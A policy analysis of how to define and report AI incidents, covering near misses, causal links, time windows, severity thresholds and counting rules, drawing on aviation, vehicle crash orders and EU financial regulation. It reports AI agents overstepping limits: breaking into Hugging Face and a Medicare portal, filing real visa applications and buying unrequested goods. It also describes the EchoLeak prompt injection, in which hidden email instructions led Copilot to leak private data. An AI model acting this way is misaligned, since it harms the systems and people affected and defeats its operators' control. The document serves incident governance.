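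The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. It runs alongside the mandatory system, under which airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA. Reporting to ASRS is voluntary and confidential. NASA operates ASRS because NASA doesn't regulate airlines or punish pilots. An analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the person who sent it. When a report points to a wider danger, ASRS alerts an organisation that can address it.

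Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, because reporting can spare them a penalty for breaking a rule. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions. Among them, the pilot must send the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date they became aware of it or should have, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received fewer than usual, 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. The reports are also used for research and in a public database, but the ratio gives some idea of how much reading a near-miss system requires.

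### What nine industries do

Wei and Heim looked for lessons for AI in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared reporting systems along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, either learning from failures or holding companies accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident, which may concern safety, security or people's rights;
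- how far the risk has developed, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm;
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with the report, such as sharing it or taking regulatory action.

People are less likely to voluntarily report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them, so few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system.

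In the industries Wei and Heim studied, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries. It can be effective. They cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a US Food and Drug Administration database. They also cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. But severe harm is rare, so they conclude that mandatory reports alone may not teach an industry enough. They recommend considering near-miss reporting for AI. Such reporting is usually voluntary in other industries, and they note a consensus among researchers that reporting one's own near miss should not lead to punishment.

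Voluntary reporting doesn't always work. The US railway regulator copied ASRS and even had NASA run the new system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to take part. These companies compete fiercely and guard technical details. They also have almost no unions, and unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

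### The case for counting near misses

Dixon and Frase argue that a near miss has much the same causes as an incident and differs mainly in its outcome. Reports of near misses can therefore reveal a new danger early. They can also show which safeguard prevented the harm, which is harder to learn from records of disasters.

Near misses are also more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. This frequency matters for AI because records of serious harm are so short.

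Recent events suggest that AI developers have the same problem that airlines had in 1974. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Earlier reports might have prompted developers to look for these incidents before the break-in. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, now scores coverage of near misses separately from whether a country requires incident reports.

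### Four objections

The number of reports could be very large. Suppose an airline's chatbot costs 40 customers money each month by giving wrong answers. At the hospital study's ratio of harmless to harmful events, it would also produce about 180 near misses a month. At a ratio of 300 to one, it would produce 12,000, more than ASRS usually receives in a month from all of US aviation. The estimates differ so much partly because the hospital study could count only events that somebody reported. A regulator can't plan its staffing with such a wide range, and it would be unwise to require a report of every near miss before testing the definition on a few companies' logs.

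Vague reporting rules make evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers facing unclear US disclosure rules denied that defects existed or were related to safety. One later issued a voluntary recall for the problems the regulator had identified. Precise rules can also leave loopholes. Some state laws exempted companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule covering events that "could have caused harm" leaves far more room for argument than either of these.

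Reports can also become evidence in court, and people and companies commonly cite fear of liability as a reason not to report. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law shielded them from legal discovery. A mandatory system may not solve this, because companies that expect lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for companies that disclose near misses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and requires officials to remove identifying details. The protection should have limits, as ASRS's does, or a company could avoid liability for reckless tests by reporting each one.

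The last objection is that common near misses may not predict rare disasters. An airline that halves its chatbot's wrong answers learns little about whether an AI agent will break into a hospital's network, because the two failures have different causes. Even in aviation, the evidence is limited. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF 2026) concluded that its confidential reports show where to direct attention but can't yet quantify how much actual risk has changed. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented.

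The TWA case is persuasive because the earlier flight went wrong in the same way and place, and only a small difference in its path kept it from hitting the mountain. A near miss like that is much better evidence about a disaster than many minor errors. The doubt about prediction therefore justifies defining near misses narrowly, but it is a weak reason to leave them out.

### A light report for near misses, a full one for harm

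A definition can include both near misses and actual harm, with different reporting duties for each. After a near miss, the company would send a short notice that names the AI system and explains what it did, which safeguard failed and what prevented the harm. After actual harm, it would also have to investigate the cause, identify who was affected and explain how it will prevent a repeat.

Gomez and colleagues built a similar distinction into a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. The most serious cases call for international coordination, while a near miss that reveals a problem elsewhere leads to a lighter "alert". In one of the ten cases they tested, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The actual harm was 2 or 3 on a five-point scale but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw, and the framework correctly produced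 an alert. However, it discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the paper also describes as a near miss, so a definition with a near-miss category can still exclude some near misses through its other tests.

Supporters of near-miss reporting disagree about whether it should be mandatory. Dixon and Frase favour mandatory reporting, as does GovAI, which also proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and weapons threats, but make near-miss reports voluntary.

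A duty to report makes sense for the most dangerous near misses at large AI developers, because the developer often holds the only records and, as the railway system shows, few companies may volunteer. Other near misses can go through a voluntary channel open to employees as well as companies, since individual pilots and crew supply most of ASRS's reports. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* adds a third channel, for the public and journalists.

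A short notice would also arrive sooner. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. The company later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Wei and Heim suggest that companies report severe incidents soon after discovery and add details later. Companies could report near misses the same way, starting with a brief notice.

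### Turning "could have" into observable conditions

A drafter can replace most of the speculation in "could have caused harm" with facts that appear in a system's logs. One is that the AI acted outside the limits its operator had set. Another is that a safeguard failed and only a later one caught the problem. With aviation's test for remaining defences, the wording might be:

> A near miss is an event in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits or gets past a safeguard, [the target harm] could credibly result, and only chance or a single working safeguard prevents it.

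The limit of one safeguard is a choice, and a drafter who worries more about missed events could allow two. Here is how the wording would apply to four events if the target harm included deaths and false government records:

| Event | Credible result | What prevented it | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car runs a stop sign at an empty junction | A fatal crash | Chance | Light |
| A car's camera misses a stop sign, but its map makes it brake while an alert safety driver watches | A fatal crash | The map, with the driver in reserve | None |
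| An AI agent buys eggs when its user only asked for prices | A small unwanted bill | Nothing | None |
| An AI agent files real visa applications instead of practice ones | False government records | The department did not process them | Light |

The egg purchase comes from Bloomberg Government's article, and the visa applications come from the Anthropic case that Hoefer describes. Both agents exceeded their instructions, but only the visa applications could credibly have led to the target harm. A reporting rule that didn't require a credible link to that harm would also cover every unwanted grocery order.

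*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, US guidance published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, shows how to write the part of a definition about authorised limits. It covers actions that compromise "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes an agent that follows a hacker's commands. Including implicit policies makes sense, because no operator can write down everything an agent must not do. But an outsider can't check a log against an unwritten rule, and the guidance also requires the actions to be "significant", which leaves the company some discretion. A mandatory reporting rule would be safer if it relied on written limits and a short list of actions that always count, such as entering another organisation's computers without permission.

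Even these conditions depend on what the developer does beforehand. If it sets loose limits, its AI will rarely exceed them. A reporting law could require developers to record each agent's limits before a test or release. It could also specify which data they must preserve, as GovAI recommends, so that an investigator can check whether a near miss went unreported.

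## Deciding how the AI system must be linked to the harm

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was running BlueCruise, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The Ford's driver was mostly looking at the navigation screen, and the Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit. BlueCruise and both drivers may have contributed to the death, so whether it counts as an AI incident depends on how strong a link the definition requires between the AI system and the harm.

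### Four degrees of link

| Link required | Who can establish it | The San Antonio crash |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was present: it was running at the time or shortly before | Anyone who can read the car's data | Qualifies |
| Someone alleges that the AI was involved | Anyone who receives the complaint | Qualifies as soon as someone blames BlueCruise |
| The AI contributed materially: it made the harm more likely or worse | An investigator | Qualifies, but only after a long investigation |
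| The AI caused the harm: without it, the harm would not have happened | An investigator or a court | Open to dispute |

Each step generally requires more evidence than the one before, though the order isn't perfect, since someone can blame an AI system that was switched off. Existing definitions fall at different points on this scale. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database requires only that an AI system be "implicated" in an alleged harm, the EU's AI Act covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and one part of California's SB 53 requires a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury".

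The official findings show why the last two rows of the table differ. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes but doesn't regulate carmakers, published *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) on this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia. The NTSB named the San Antonio driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and the system's inability to detect the stopped car as a contributing factor. It also attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. A lawyer for the victim's family could argue that the driver would have watched the road without BlueCruise, and Ford could reply that he ignored the system's warnings.

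The contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash was a design choice. Ford's system let the driver travel about 27 mph over the speed limit through a work zone. A definition that covers only an AI system's "malfunction" could exclude this crash, because the system was working as Ford had designed it.

The OECD's monitor avoids these arguments. Its reasoning in *NTSB Investigates Fatal Ford BlueCruise AI Crashes* (2026), the entry on the two crashes, is that BlueCruise is an AI system and that the crashes killed people.

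### Why a first report shouldn't depend on proof of cause

Establishing the cause of a crash can take years. The NTSB issued its findings on the San Antonio crash on 31 March 2026, 25 months after it happened. If Ford had needed to report the crash only once someone had established its cause, the regulator could have waited two years to learn of a danger that was still on the road.

The company that has to report also tends to hold the evidence. BlueCruise's main recording module captured nothing of the San Antonio crash, and the NTSB found that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford itself needed a special tool from a supplier to read some of the data. If a rule requires proof, such a company has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, and its lawyers may treat every report as an admission of fault.

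A looser link makes sense for a first report because reporting is less burdensome than the consequences that may follow. A regulator can require notice whenever an AI system was running when the harm occurred, but require evidence of a defect before ordering a recall. An insurer might likewise accept early notice of a claim based on an allegation, but demand proof before paying.

### A time window in place of proof

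The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has used this approach for automated vehicles since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and bind the manufacturers and operators named in the order. The order covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as BlueCruise, which can steer and control speed together while a human stays responsible. It also covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which are designed to do all the driving in at least some conditions.

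A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash was serious enough:

| | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Report within five days** | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user struck | The same, except for towing |
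| **Report by the 15th of the next month** | Other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000, or with less damage if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | None |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives "notice", which includes any information from any source, such as a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the facts. It must send an update when it learns something materially new about key details, such as whether the system was on. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

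The 2025 amendment relaxed the order by abolishing a one-day deadline for the worst crashes, dropping towing as a criterion for Level 2 vehicles, and adding the $1,000 threshold. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) responded to 14 public comments and kept the rules unchanged, although the agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The agency defended the 30-second window as long enough to cover the handover between car and driver, including any confusion about who is in control. It also rejected calls to verify crashes first because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh.

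NHTSA expects about 9,574 submissions a year and estimates that they will take companies 19,208 hours in total, or about two hours each. This is a modest amount of work for a reporting requirement that avoids arguments about cause.

### What the window misses and what it brings in

The window can cover too many crashes or too few. If a drunk driver hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light and the drunk driver's airbag goes off, the robotaxi's operator must file a report within five days, even though the robotaxi did not cause the crash. The order also requires a report when a driver switches off Level 2 assistance and crashes through his own carelessness 25 seconds later. The same applies if he crashes after trying and failing to switch the system on, because the order counts attempts. These are false triggers if the target harm is crashes that the automation helped to cause.

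The missed events fall into several groups:

- The system hands over control, the driver never regains a grasp of the traffic, and the crash comes 40 seconds later.
- The car brakes sharply for no reason and injures a passenger without hitting anything. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so this doesn't count unless another vehicle crashes as a result.
- The car was using only adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but doesn't steer. That is Level 1, which the order does not cover.
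- A Level 2 car causes expensive damage, but nobody goes to hospital, no airbag deploys and the car hits no unprotected road user.
- The manufacturer never finds out about the crash.

A longer window would catch the first group but bring in more unrelated crashes. NHTSA notes that changing the window would also make reports from before and after the change harder to compare. Catching the other groups would require a different indicator or a wider scope.

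The last group may be the largest. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, calls the reliance on notice "a significant weakness" in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. A company that collects no crash data from its cars receives no notice from them, so it may have nothing to report. Ford collected data on BlueCruise's performance but had not designed the system to detect crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

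Consumer Reports wants to require any manufacturer with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles to identify and report incidents. The NTSB goes further and recommends requiring new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes automatically. NHTSA replied to its critics, correctly, that notice already includes information from any source, but this doesn't help when no source contacts the company.

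### Why raw counts can't rank manufacturers

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. These figures are not enough to conclude that Tesla's system is far more dangerous.

Tesla listed data sent by the car as the source for 83% of its reports. Ford listed it for two of the 35, and in one of those, according to the description, the driver had reported the crash. Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes. One learns of 90% of them from its cars, while the other relies on customers and learns of 5%. The first reports 900 crashes and the second 50, although their cars are equally safe.

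The counts also don't adjust for how many cars each company has on the road or how far they travel with the system on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the page where it publishes the data, warns against using the counts to compare companies and adds that some companies have confused the two types of automation in their reports. NHTSA has declined to collect mileage because it uses the reports to find crashes worth investigating, which doesn't require a fair sample. A drafter who wants to compare AI developers would need a measure of use and a common standard for detection.

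### Late and incomplete reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault.

The best-documented failure was an incomplete report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The time window worked well here. Cruise had to report the crash because the robotaxi was driving itself and had struck a pedestrian. A test of cause could have led to an argument, since another driver had started the chain of events.

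Cruise filed a report the next day and another later, but left the dragging out of both. According to Cruise's own account, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that the company published in January 2024, staff knew about the dragging before they met regulators on 3 October. They planned to show a video without explaining it, but connection problems interfered with the video in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. The law firm blamed poor leadership and bad judgement and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive. Engineers hired for the review found that the robotaxi pulled over because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

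California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

So even when a rule clearly defines what triggers a report, the report can omit the most important fact. Specific questions leave less room for omissions than a free-text description. A drafter can ask, for example, what the AI system did before, during and after the first harm, and whether a human or another system intervened. NHTSA's form also lets companies request confidentiality for parts of the description, which Consumer Reports opposes because outsiders often need those details to understand a crash.

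### Deaths after long chatbot conversations

A time window suits car crashes because a driving error usually causes harm within seconds. A drafter could adapt it to AI agents, for example by requiring a report when an important computer system fails within 24 hours of an agent changing it. This rule would miss a failure caused by a change the agent made a month earlier, but anyone with the logs could check whether the condition was met. It is much harder to choose a window when someone dies after talking to a chatbot for months.

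In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. A judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and those of several other families, so her case ended without a ruling on what caused her son's death.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family, while OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It said he had shown signs of risk long before he used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use, and had been directed by ChatGPT more than 100 times to seek help.

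A reporting rule can't wait for courts to resolve such disputes, and it needs an indicator that doesn't depend on the answer. The main candidates all have serious gaps:

| Indicator | What it would miss | What it would wrongly include |
|---|---|---|
| The user died by suicide within 30 days of using the chatbot | Deaths that the developer never hears about | Deaths that had nothing to do with the chatbot |
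| A relative, coroner or lawsuit blames the chatbot | Deaths after which nobody reads the conversations | Mistaken accusations |
| The user expressed an intent to die and got no safe response | Users who only hint at it or present it as fiction | Jokes and messages that the software misread |
| Software flagged many messages from the same user | Short crises, and users with several accounts | Novelists, and people who are recovering and talk about it often |

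The first indicator, which requires only that the person had used a chatbot, is close to useless for suicides. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. If 40% of those who died in a similar year had used a chatbot in their last month, the indicator would count almost 20,000 deaths, even if chatbots had contributed to none of them.

An allegation is better evidence, but it comes late and depends on a family finding the conversations. The Florida lawsuit was filed eight months after the death it concerned, and the Raine lawsuit four months after.

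Expressed intent without a safe response is the most promising of the four indicators because it can reveal a failure while the user is still alive. But if a "safe response" means giving a crisis line's number, OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT gave safe responses repeatedly in the Raine case. The family's complaint is about the other things it said. A better indicator would count any reply that encourages self-harm, gives information about methods or discourages the user from seeking help, whatever else the chatbot said.

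Even that would miss some deaths, because a rule limited to suicidal intent could overlook a user who is a danger to someone else. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her.

The number of reports is also a problem. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people. If 1% of them received an unsafe reply, a rule requiring individual reports would produce 12,000 reports a week. Each would be about a person in crisis who had not agreed to share the conversation with a government.

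Two reporting requirements would therefore be more sensible. Developers would regularly report an estimate of the total number of unsafe replies, based on a sample of conversations checked by outside reviewers. They would also report an individual case when they learn of a death or serious injury and either someone blames the chatbot or their own records show an unsafe reply. Accepting either condition avoids relying entirely on the family or the developer.

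California's SB 243, as signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users were in distress or that the software was good at detecting distress. In either case, the number doesn't show how often the software failed.

### Investigating the cause after the report

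Once a report arrives, someone still has to work out what went wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a method borrowed from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. They divide possible causes into three kinds, and link each to the records that an investigator would need. The case of the Anthropic model that filed real visa applications instead of practice ones shows how it could work:

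| Kind of factor | What to ask in the visa case | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System: how the developer trained and built the agent | Did any safeguard block live government websites? | The developer's standing instructions, logs from the software around the model, and a history of changes |
| Contextual: the task, tools and information the agent had | Why did the practice form fail to load, and what had the tester asked for? | The tester's instructions, the pages the agent saw, and tool versions and errors |
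| Cognitive: errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Did the agent mistake the real website for a practice one, or recognise it and carry on? | The model's written reasoning and its actions |

The written reasoning and the record of actions can help with all three kinds, though Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. They use "cognitive" to describe flaws in the agent's observable behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

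The three kinds often combine, which is another reason not to make a first report depend on a single cause. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. The attack, known as EchoLeak, needed a malicious email (context) and filters that failed to stop it (system). Public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for its user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Investigators would need the full logs to find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

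Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact version of the AI system, basic details of its tools, and logs with sensitive information removed. The developer would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask for them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. When they wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could have nothing stored.

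Keeping records for thirty days may be enough when an agent crashes a server, but it would be too short when a death leads to a complaint four or eight months later. For chatbots, the duty to preserve a conversation should begin when the developer's software flags it, because the record may be gone by the time a family complains.

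## Setting severity thresholds, counting events and starting the clock

Suppose a company's AI tool screens 50,000 job applicants for 40 employers and wrongly rejects 1,000 of them, or 2%. Each of them loses a chance at a job. A single rejection would not meet most severity thresholds, but all 1,000 together might. Whether and when the company has to report the rejections depends on the severity threshold, whether they count as one event, and when the reporting deadline starts to run.

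### Numbers, categories and judgements

A severity threshold can be a number of people, euros or hours. It can also be a category of harm, such as any death, or a judgement that the harm was "serious".

| Threshold | Clarity | Speed | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number:** 500 people wrongly rejected | High, once the definition says whom to count | Fast if the system logs the harm, slow if someone has to investigate | Split one event into several, or never count |
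| **Category:** a death, or a failure of critical infrastructure | High for deaths, lower for infrastructure unless the law lists what is critical | Usually fast | Dispute the category |
| **Judgement:** "serious" harm | Low | Slow, because staff may consult lawyers first | Decide that the harm wasn't serious |

Numerical thresholds are the easiest to check, but a drafter can set them so high that they exclude almost every incident. This is a common worry about California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Numerical thresholds also favour harms that are easy to count. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that severity scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm. The scales also don't adjust for who the victims are, although the same fake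 sexual image is more serious when it shows a child.

A threshold based on judgement can cover harms nobody foresaw, but it is hard to apply quickly. One of the EU AI Act's tests is whether there was an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which a company is unlikely to settle within days. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable stand-ins before an incident happens. For the screening tool, one could be a gap of a stated size between its acceptance rates for men and women.

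### How DORA combines several numbers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures since January 2025. It isn't an AI law, but it is a useful precedent because it combines several thresholds and already has a year of results. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) contains the figures, which remain in force. An incident must affect critical services, and it must usually meet at least two of these six thresholds:

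| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial counterparties involved; more than 10% of an average day's transactions, by number or value; or any client or counterparty that matters especially to the firm's business or the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
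| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in at least two member states |
| Data | A loss, corruption or exposure of data that damages the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000, actual or likely |

A malicious intrusion that affects critical services and may lead to data losses counts as major without a second threshold.

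Suppose a bank's AI fraud filter starts blocking legitimate card payments, a critical service, at 14:00 on a Tuesday, and staff fix it at 17:00. The filter blocks 30,000 of the bank's 400,000 card users (7.5%) and about 7% of a normal day's payments by both number and value. The fault costs €70,000, stays within one country and exposes no data. None of this meets a threshold, but the incident meets the duration threshold because payments are partly unavailable for three hours.

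The bank then has to report the incident if many customers complain, because that meets a second threshold, the one for reputation. If staff had fixed the filter by 15:45, the same complaints would not have been enough. Requiring two thresholds means that a few complaints alone don't trigger a report, but reputation, the least precise criterion, can still decide the result. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), a position paper from a lobby group for large banks, objects that the media criterion leaves room for subjective judgement, for example about whether social media posts count.

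According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), firms reported 3,383 major incidents in DORA's first year. Most qualified as major because of their duration or the number of clients and transactions affected. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. For about half, firms reported costs below €1,000 or none, though the authorities suspect that some firms wrongly left out staff time.

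The authorities suggest that quick detection and repair limited the harm. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) instead concludes that the thresholds are "only loosely aligned with actual impact". It recommends that next year's review of DORA drop downtime and cost as criteria and raise the geographical threshold to three countries. Both sides have a stake, since the authorities drafted the thresholds and AFME's members have to file the reports. The 10% rule may also explain some of the small numbers, because a firm with 5,000 clients exceeds the threshold when a failure affects 501 of them.

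The disagreement is about what DORA is meant to catch. Many of these reports look like false triggers if the purpose is to catch harm to clients, but if it is to find fragile systems, a three-hour outage at night is worth reporting even when no client noticed. AFME asks the authorities to say which purpose comes first. The first-year figures can't provide a miss rate because, like the AI Incident Database, they leave out unreported failures.

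### When an incident begins and ends

Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's templates for AI incidents ask for a start date and an end date without defining either. The screening tool's incident could end when the company fixes the software or when the last wrongly rejected applicant gets a new review. If duration is a severity criterion, the choice of end date can change the incident's severity.

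DORA has more precise rules. Duration runs from the moment the incident occurs until the firm resolves it. If the firm doesn't know when the incident began, it counts from detection, or from an earlier start shown in its logs. Downtime includes any backlog, so a bank that restores its payment system at noon but clears the delayed payments at 18:00 must count the extra six hours. By the same logic, the screening tool's incident would last until the company had corrected its past decisions. A form could also have reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, an approach Sidhu and colleagues describe.

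A company could have a small fault every week and never reach a threshold. DORA treats such faults as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the usual criteria. All but the smallest firms have to check for them every month. AFME wants to abolish the rule on recurring faults, arguing that a root-cause label such as "change management" can cover a weak control, a problem in one service or a single employee's error. That is a good argument for narrower labels, but abolishing the rule would let frequent small failures go unreported.

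One failure can also produce dozens of DORA reports, according to the European Supervisory Authorities, because every affected firm has to report an incident that is major for that firm. In February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped the eurozone's T2 settlement system for about ten hours, and the number of reports jumped. The number of separate failures must therefore be lower than the total of 3,383 reports. DORA lets a shared supplier file one combined report for its clients under certain conditions. An AI law could let a model developer do the same, or give all reports about one fault a common reference number.

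### Counting the 1,000 rejected applicants

Suppose a law requires a report when an incident wrongly deprives at least 500 people of a chance at a job. Each of the 40 employers had 1,250 applicants. The first version of the tool screened 30,000 applicants and the second screened 20,000, with the same error rate. Both versions had the same two faults. They penalised career breaks, which deprived 700 people of their chance, and misread two-column CVs, which deprived another 300.

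| Unit of counting | Number of incidents | Largest incident | Report required? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1,000 | 1 person | No | Small harms never add up |
| Deployment (one employer's use of the tool) | 40 | 25 people | No | A fault can spread thinly over many customers |
| Model version | 2 | 600 people | Yes, for the first version | Frequent updates split the total |
| Cause | 2 | 700 people | Yes, for career breaks | Someone has to find the cause first |

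Counting by version is easy to exploit. If the company had released five versions and screened 10,000 people with each, every version would have wrongly rejected 200 people and none would have reached the 500-person threshold.

The final count of incidents is best made by cause, because the cause is what the company has to fix. But a company can't count causes if it never investigates. A drafter can solve this with a provisional rule that counts wrong decisions of the same kind by the same tool within 12 months as one incident, whatever the version or customer, unless an investigation finds separate causes. All 1,000 rejections would then count as one incident from the start. The report should still list the number of people, deployments and versions so that others can regroup the cases.

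A fixed total also treats large and small tools differently. A tool that wrongly rejects 0.1% of a million applicants harms 1,000 people, while one that wrongly rejects 2% of 2,000 applicants harms only 40, even though its error rate is 20 times higher. DORA addresses this by using two thresholds, 10% of clients and 100,000 clients, so that severe failures at small firms meet the first and widespread failures at large firms meet the second. The hiring law could likewise require a report at 500 people, or at 1% of applicants if that is at least 20 people.

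The company also needs a way to estimate how many rejections were wrong, since its logs won't show this. Suppose the tool rejected 40,000 of the 50,000 applicants. An auditor rechecks 800 of those rejections at random and finds that 20 were wrong, or 2.5%, which suggests about 1,000 in total. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between about 650 and 1,530. Even the low end is above 500, so the company would have to report even if it hasn't identified every victim. DORA similarly lets firms estimate how many clients an incident affected.

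### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez and colleagues combine most of these choices in their framework for international responses. They started with 27 possible criteria, drawn from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, and kept eight. A user applies them in order:

1. **Cause:** was AI causally involved?
2. **Scope:** does an exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
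3. **Immediate triggers:** is it one of the three events, such as the theft of model weights, that lead to escalation before anyone confirms harm?
4. **Pattern:** is the event part of a group that users should assess together?
5. **Severity:** what kind of harm occurred, and how bad was it on a five-level scale?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require cooperation across borders?
7. **Irreversibility:** could permanent harm have effects in other countries?
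8. **Near miss:** did the event reveal a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

The pattern test applies before the severity test, so many small harms can qualify together. It groups events that occur within a set period and share one of three kinds of root cause. The events at the 40 employers have a technical link because the employers use the same model. If rival tools also penalised career breaks, the link would be a shared capability, meaning similar behaviour in different models. A contextual link could be a common way of using the tools, or the same attacker.

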